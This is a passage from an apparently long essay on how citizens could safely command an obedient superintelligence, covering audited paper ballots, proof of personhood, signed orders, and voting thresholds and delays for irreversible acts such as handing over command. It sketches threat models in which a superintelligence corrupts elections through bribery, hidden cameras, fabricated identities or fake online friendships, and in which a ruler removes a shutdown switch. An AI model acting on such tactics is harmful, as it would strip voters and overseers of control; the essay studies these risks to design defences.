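which is about 5 percent for 1,000 ballots and 0.25 percent for 2,000. If the reported result is 52 percent, 150 ballots are enough for the 5 percent level. These numbers are the same for a town and for a country of 40 million. If any ballot doesn't match, the auditors draw more, and in the end they may have to count everything by hand.

The audit works even if the scanners can't be trusted, as long as they store their records before anyone chooses the sample and the paper ballots remain as voters marked them. People should choose the sample by rolling dice in public, because a computer could pick ballots it hadn't tampered with. To reverse a 50.3 percent result by changing paper, an attacker would have to alter 120,000 of 40 million ballots, in many buildings and while observers watched. A superintelligence could bribe or threaten people into helping, but each additional helper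 could expose it. This protection would be weaker if robots transported and stored the ballots.

Secrecy is harder to protect than the count. No audit would reveal a pinhead-sized camera in the ceiling of a voting booth, and voters who only suspected one was there might vote differently. Even so, paper ballots cast in a booth resist a superintelligence better than any other method considered here. Citizens have to travel to vote this way, which is bearable if they answer their 26 questions on two voting days a year, but they could not use paper for daily decisions.

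### Proof that each voter is one person

Neither paper ballots nor cryptography helps if the roll is full of people who don't exist. *TRIP* assumes the roll is correct, but it lets anyone count the active registrations and compare the total with the census. This would expose a million invented voters but not a few thousand.

Voters usually prove who they are with identity documents, which depend on a government database that a superintelligence could edit. Officials could keep a paper copy of the register in each district and compare it with the database.

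Iris or face scans can be used to look for duplicate registrations without relying on documents. Among 40 million people there are about 800 trillion pairs, so a scanner that wrongly matched only one pair in a trillion would still mistake about 800 pairs of different people for duplicates. A superintelligence that had broken into the scanner could also feed it fabricated iris images for people who don't exist.

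Another approach is to have existing members vouch for new ones. This works as long as friendships are hard to fake. A system that could maintain millions of online friendships for years would get many sincere references for people it had made up.

The method that depends least on records is the "pseudonym party". Everyone gathers at local meeting places at the same hour, and each person receives one anonymous token on the way out. Nobody can collect two tokens because nobody can be in two places at once. Merino and colleagues suggest handing out their real and fake credentials at such events, so that people couldn't sell their tokens either. But attendance doesn't prove citizenship, the method excludes people who are ill or at work, and dishonest organisers could print extra tokens. It would also stop working if anyone built robots that could pass for people.

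Each of these methods shows at most that a person exists. A real, unique citizen may still vote under threat, so proof of personhood can't replace a private voting booth.

### From the result to the order

After the count, somebody has to tell the superintelligence who won. If a single election official does this, that official has more power than all the voters. Scott Alexander suggested in passing on Astral Codex Ten that 51 percent of voters should have to sign each military order with their own private keys, which would remove the need for such an official. A private key is a secret number that produces signatures nobody else can forge. In a country of 40 million adults, no small group could honestly assemble the 20.4 million signatures required. The plan still has several problems.

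The rule requires 51 percent of all voters to sign an order, not just 51 percent of those who take part. Swiss turnout is often below 51 percent, so an order could fail even if every participant signed it. At 66 percent turnout, the highest in recent Swiss federal votes, 77 percent of participants would have to sign.

**Lost keys.** If a professional cryptographer can lose a key within weeks, millions of ordinary people will lose theirs. If 3 percent of keys disappeared each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than 51 percent would be left after 23 years, and even a unanimous public could not give an order. So some office has to issue replacements. An office that can replace 20 million keys can also issue them to itself and take command of the army.

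Most people would keep their signing keys on a phone. A flaw in one common phone model could let a thief produce millions of valid signatures, and an obedient system would have no grounds to reject them. Keys on separate cards would be safer from software attacks, but a family member or employer could take the cards away.

A public signature proves how a person voted. Anyone could see who had approved a war and who had not, and a government could punish those who had not. Voters could sign with anonymous credentials like Votegral's, but they would then need a private booth again.

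A ballistic missile can cross an ocean in about half an hour, and at three in the morning most of the 20.4 million signers would be asleep. Voters could sign a standing order to repel any attack, but the superintelligence or a few officers would then make the important decision of what counts as an attack.

The plan is therefore best suited to rare orders that can wait for weeks, and paper ballots would handle those with less risk. Citizens could vote in booths, auditors could check the ballots by hand, and nine certifiers chosen by rival institutions could each hold a key. The superintelligence would act only on a result that at least five of them had signed. The certifiers could sign a false result or refuse to sign a true one. But the audit would be public, so people could see what they had done, and could stop a wrongly signed order if the superintelligence had to wait before carrying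 it out.

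## Votes on irreversible acts and on ending popular command

A waiting period can stop a wrongly signed order, but not one that voters honestly approve and regret only after the superintelligence has acted. How much of the damage they can then repair depends on what they ordered.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Voters who regret a block of flats can have it demolished, and they lose only time and money. Other acts are harder to undo:

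- **Releasing something that spreads by itself.** Voters might counter a gene drive by releasing a second one, but they could not return the wild population to exactly what it was.
- **Altering human nature.** Suppose voters order the system to make every child born from now on more contented. Engineers might be able to reverse the genetic change, but in fifty years most voters would be contented people who saw no reason to.
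- **Committing distant resources.** Voters could send self-copying machines to other stars at 99 percent of the speed of light. If they changed their minds fifty years later, a radio message would take about 5,000 years to catch up.
- **Handing over command for good.** Voters could order the system to obey one person and ignore all later votes. An obedient system would then ignore the vote to take command back.

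Failing to act can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD points out in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that benefits as well as costs may be irreversible. If a child dies of malaria while voters study the gene drive, that loss is permanent.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a gene drive has a 0.7 probability of working, which would be worth 10, and a 0.3 probability of damaging the food supply, which would be worth −10. Releasing it now is worth

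0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

A year of field trials would reveal which it is, at a cost of 1 in delayed benefits. Voters would then release the drive only if it worked, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 − 1 = 6

Someone who asks only whether the benefits exceed the costs would release the drive now, because 4 is more than 0, and would miss the better choice. Arrow and Fisher made this point about developing wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If people can't restore the wilderness but may later learn what it is worth, preserving it has an extra value that an ordinary cost-benefit calculation omits. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible act.

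In the example, the trials prevent an average loss of 3, so they are worth running if waiting for them loses less than that. They also have to be accurate. If they give the right answer with probability q, waiting is worth 7q − 3(1 − q) − 1, or 10q − 4. That exceeds 4, the value of releasing the drive immediately, only if q is above 0.8.

A superintelligence could make trials faster, cheaper and more accurate, which would strengthen the case for waiting. A superintelligence would help less if people were unsure how they themselves would react to a change. For example, voters might have to live with more contented children for decades before they knew whether they had lost something.

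### Why groups wait badly

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, show that a group can lose by having the option to wait, although a person deciding alone never can, because he or she can ignore it. In their model, people vote on a project in two periods, and nobody can cancel it once it starts. They know whether they would gain from it in the first period but not whether they would gain in the second.

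Suppose a project costs everyone 2 a year and gives 10 a year to those it benefits. Each voter has an even chance of benefiting in each of two years. Someone who won't benefit this year loses 2 now but expects to gain 3 next year (half of 10, minus 2), for a total of 1. If this is the only vote, that person approves, and so does everyone else. If there will be another vote next year, the project has about an even chance of passing then, so waiting is worth about 1.5 to that person, who votes to wait. In a large electorate, the average gain per person falls from 6 to about 3.75, because the project often starts late or never starts.

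A higher threshold reduces this problem. It makes people more willing to approve good projects immediately, because later approval is less certain, and less willing to approve bad ones, because a later majority is less likely to force a bad project on them. Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold is between 63.6 and 66.7 percent if each voter has an even chance of gaining and projects range evenly from good to bad. If there were only one chance to vote, a simple majority would be best. These figures are for projects with modest stakes, so they don't establish a safe threshold for altering human nature.

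In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2019) study a series of votes that can continue indefinitely. In each period, the electorate chooses between staying, which allows another vote, and leaving, which is final. Shortly before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the campaigner Nigel Farage said that a 52–48 percent win for staying would be "unfinished business". Leaving then won with 51.9 percent, and that result was final.

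Their most worrying result is that a simple majority may leave quickly even when nearly everyone would be better off staying for good. A voter who would gain from leaving today may still prefer to stay forever. But if she expects the others to leave soon anyway, staying today only delays the exit, and she loses today's gain. So she votes to leave, as do others who reason the same way. A high enough threshold prevents this by making an early exit less likely, which gives people a reason to stay.

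Setting the threshold too low is also more dangerous than setting it too high. The loss from leaving too easily can grow without limit as people give more weight to the future. When leaving is usually a good idea, the harm from too high a threshold is limited, because some people who would lose by leaving today vote to leave anyway to avoid a long wait.

### Fifty chances to make one mistake

Voters can reject an irreversible order many times, but they can approve it only once. Suppose a proposal to hand over command has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, and its supporters bring it back until they have had 50 votes. If the votes are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is

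1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Now suppose each approval needs a second vote to confirm it, also with a 5 percent chance. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, and the chance over 50 attempts is

1 − 0.9975^50 ≈ 12%

Real votes are not independent, and it matters a great deal which ones resemble each other:

| How the votes are related | One approval needed | Two approvals needed |
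|---|---|---|
| All are independent | 92% | 12% |
| After a first approval, the confirming vote passes 80% of the time | 92% | 87% |
| Opinion never changes, so all have the same result | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, the confirming vote adds almost nothing, because whatever persuaded people the first time still persuades them. This would happen if the second vote came a week later, during the same panic. In the last row, 5 percent is the chance that the public wants the handover, and repeating the vote doesn't change that chance.

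So a confirming vote should come late enough for the mood to pass, as it had by the morning after the Athenians condemned Mytilene, and voters should hear new evidence between the two votes. The votes would still be somewhat correlated after any delay, because people who gain from an order this year will often gain next year too. Moldovanu and Rosar find that this correlation makes high thresholds more important.

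Limiting the number of attempts also helps. With one attempt every ten years and a confirming vote each time, the chance over 50 years would be about 1 percent. But popular command is supposed to last, and over 1,000 years the chance would be about 22 percent.

### Voters and parliaments that gave up their power

After the disaster in Sicily, a group of oligarchs told the Athenians that Persia would pay for the war only if they gave up democracy. The group's supporters had murdered several democratic politicians, and people were afraid to speak against the group. In 411 BCE, at a meeting outside the city walls, the assembly lifted the penalties for unlawful proposals, its main legal protection, and then gave power to a council of 400. But the navy, based on the island of Samos, stayed loyal to democracy and elected its own generals. The Four Hundred fell after about four months, and full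 democracy returned in 410.

**France, 1851.** The constitution barred the president, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, from a second consecutive term, so he dissolved parliament by force. Soldiers killed hundreds of people in Paris, and the authorities arrested more than 20,000 opponents across the country. Less than three weeks later, he held a plebiscite on whether he could write a new constitution, and the official count was about 92 percent in favor. He made himself emperor the next year. France became a republic again in 1870, after the Prussian army captured him in battle.

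**Germany's Enabling Act of 1933** let Hitler's government pass laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority. According to the Bundestag's information sheet *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933*, the government had annulled the seats of all 81 Communist members, and the police and Nazi paramilitaries had arrested other opponents, killed them or driven them abroad. The governing parties were still 31 votes short, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted*. Hitler won over the Catholic Centre Party with promises that he mostly broke. With paramilitaries surrounding the building, 444 members voted for the act and 94, all Social Democrats, voted against. It would have passed even if all the Communists had voted no. The Allies repealed it in September 1945, after defeating Germany.

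None of these votes was free, so they are poor evidence that people will give up their power without coercion. They do show that a formal vote, even one requiring a two-thirds majority, can make a seizure of power look legal.

A less violent case is Newfoundland, a self-governing dominion that was nearly bankrupt. In 1933 its legislature agreed to suspend itself and let a commission appointed by Britain govern. Newfoundlanders regained a vote because Britain was willing to give it back. In 1948 it offered them a choice of governments, and about 52 percent of voters chose to join Canada.

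### Recovery from a new master

In Athens, France and Germany, democracy came back because the new rulers had enemies with ships or armies. If voters gave one man command of an obedient superintelligence, it could disarm a navy loyal to the democracy before the sailors heard about the vote. A foreign country with its own superintelligence might resist him, but it could also keep the command for itself instead of returning it to the voters.

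The new master might hand command back voluntarily, as Britain did, or die without naming an heir. Neither is reliable, because people who hold unlimited power seldom give it up, and he could order the system to keep him alive as long as possible.

Voters could also give several hundred citizens an emergency switch that lets them shut the system down together. But a new master could have the switch removed on his first day, unless the voters had already ordered the system to protect it even from him. Any right to a later vote would need the same protection. Voters who want to be able to undo the handover must therefore give the system an order beforehand that outranks whatever a new master says, in which case they have not really handed over command for good.

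### Whether a people may abolish its own rule

The philosopher Karl Popper discussed an old paradox in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). If the people should rule, and the majority decides that a tyrant should rule instead, a believer in majority rule seems bound both to accept the tyrant and to oppose him. Popper avoided the contradiction by defining democracy as a way for people to remove bad governments without bloodshed. Someone who values democracy for that reason can consistently resist a majority that votes to make its rulers irremovable.

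In 1937 Karl Loewenstein, a political scientist who had fled Nazi Germany, called for "militant democracy", in which the state would restrict the rights of movements that used elections and free speech to destroy both. West Germany later adopted a similar policy. Its constitutional court can ban parties that threaten the democratic order, and it banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956.

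A ban on anti-democratic movements is dangerous because somebody has to decide which movements it covers. Hitler's government excluded the Communists from parliament under an emergency decree that it justified as a defence of the state. If a superintelligence enforced such a ban, whoever controlled the definition of "anti-democratic" could silence all their critics.

Popular command could defend itself more narrowly if the system let people argue for its abolition, form parties around the idea and even vote for it, and refused only to carry out the result. This would avoid judging citizens' opinions, but someone would still have to decide which orders amounted to abolition.

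Some constitutions contain rules of this sort, which no majority can amend. The German constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that affects its basic principles, including democracy and human dignity. Since 1884, France has forbidden changes to its republican form of government.

The usual objection is that such clauses let the dead govern the living. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after that long. The objection is strong against a clause that fixes tax rates or a state religion, but much weaker against one that preserves the vote. Ending popular command would let one generation take the vote away from all later ones, so Jefferson's principle is itself a good reason to forbid it.

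The question is harder if 95 percent of voters freely and repeatedly choose to hand over command, perhaps because they think a wise ruler would do better. The rules could give them almost everything they want by letting them appoint the ruler for five years and renew the appointment for as long as they liked. But they couldn't prevent later voters from ending it.

Letting electorates withdraw at regular intervals is a drawback when an agreement needs to be permanent. For example, two hostile countries might avoid a war by placing both their superintelligences under rules that neither could ever change. If each electorate could withdraw every five years, neither country would fully trust the other.

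An unamendable rule is also more dangerous in a machine than in a constitution. Citizens can overthrow or replace a bad constitution, but an obedient system would enforce a badly worded rule forever. For example, a seemingly harmless rule that nobody can ever lose the vote could give permanent control to a digital mind that had copied itself a billion times. Adopting an unamendable rule is itself an irreversible act and needs the same care as the acts the rule forbids. The rule should probably say little more than that voters can cancel any order and that regular secret ballots must continue.

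### Choosing the safeguards

Delay is most useful for acts with high stakes and no deadline. Sending machines to the stars is the clearest example, because waiting a century would reduce what humanity could eventually reach by only a tiny fraction.

Delay can kill people. Suppose a new disease kills 20,000 people a day, and only a vaccine that spreads from person to person could stop it quickly. About 2 million people would die during a 100-day wait. If the wait would reveal any hidden flaw in the vaccine, and such a flaw would kill 50 million people, waiting saves lives on average only if the chance of a flaw is above roughly 4 percent. If the chance were 1 percent, a fixed waiting period would be a terrible rule.

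An emergency exception to a waiting period could allow a vote within days, with approval requiring three quarters. It could also require the system to use the most reversible measure that would work, such as releasing the vaccine on one island first. The exception should never cover a permanent transfer of command, because a temporary transfer would be enough in any emergency that required one.

Repeated votes suit acts that can wait a year or two. Moldovanu and Rosar find that requiring two majorities in a row prevents a hasty exit without the need to find the right threshold, though it causes some needless delay. Requiring two simple majorities often works better than requiring two supermajorities, because under a high threshold a good proposal is more likely to fail its second vote and have to start again.

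They also propose a rule that treats the two sides alike. With a 60 percent threshold, the order passes if at least that share supports it, fails permanently if at least that share opposes it, and otherwise goes to another vote. In many of the cases they model, this avoids both hasty exits and needless delays. But under popular command, a permanent rejection would also bind later voters, so a 20-year ban on reopening the question would be better.

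Raising the threshold after each failed vote makes it harder for supporters to win by trying repeatedly. If each increase halved the chance of success, from 5 percent to 2.5 and so on, the chance of ever winning would stay below 10 percent however often they tried. But some good ideas fail at first. If Switzerland had raised the threshold to 70 percent after rejecting women's suffrage in 1959, the measure would have failed again in 1971, when 66 percent of male voters supported it. The threshold should rise only for acts that voters can't undo, and it could return to its original level after a generation.

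Expiry dates are weaker than they look. The Enabling Act was due to expire after four years. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Extension of the “Enabling Act”*, an all-Nazi parliament extended it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler made it permanent by decree in 1943. A superintelligence could enforce an expiry date more strictly than German officials did by refusing to obey the ruler after that date. This would work only if the ruler couldn't change the date, choose who voted on renewal or count the votes. A temporary ruler would also have to be unable to order anything irreversible, such as the release of a gene drive, because the end of their term wouldn't undo it.

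These considerations suggest different rules for different acts:

| Act | Harm from waiting | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Release a gene drive against malaria | Deaths every day | A trial on an island, then two votes several months apart |
| Change human nature | Small, except for serious diseases | Two votes a generation apart, with a high threshold |
| Send machines to the stars | Very small | Several votes over decades |
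| Hand over command for good | None that a temporary transfer couldn't avoid | A ban |

Somebody has to decide how reversible an order is, and its supporters will usually say that it is easy to reverse. An independent jury could classify each order after hearing from those who oppose it, and treat doubtful cases as irreversible unless delay would lead to deaths.

Citizens could hand over command without ever voting to do so, and no jury would catch it. They might keep renewing temporary appointments until nobody remembered how to judge an order, write a question or count a ballot. That loss of skill might be irreversible, even though each renewal could be reversed. One precaution would be to suspend every such appointment for a month each year and have citizens give the orders themselves.
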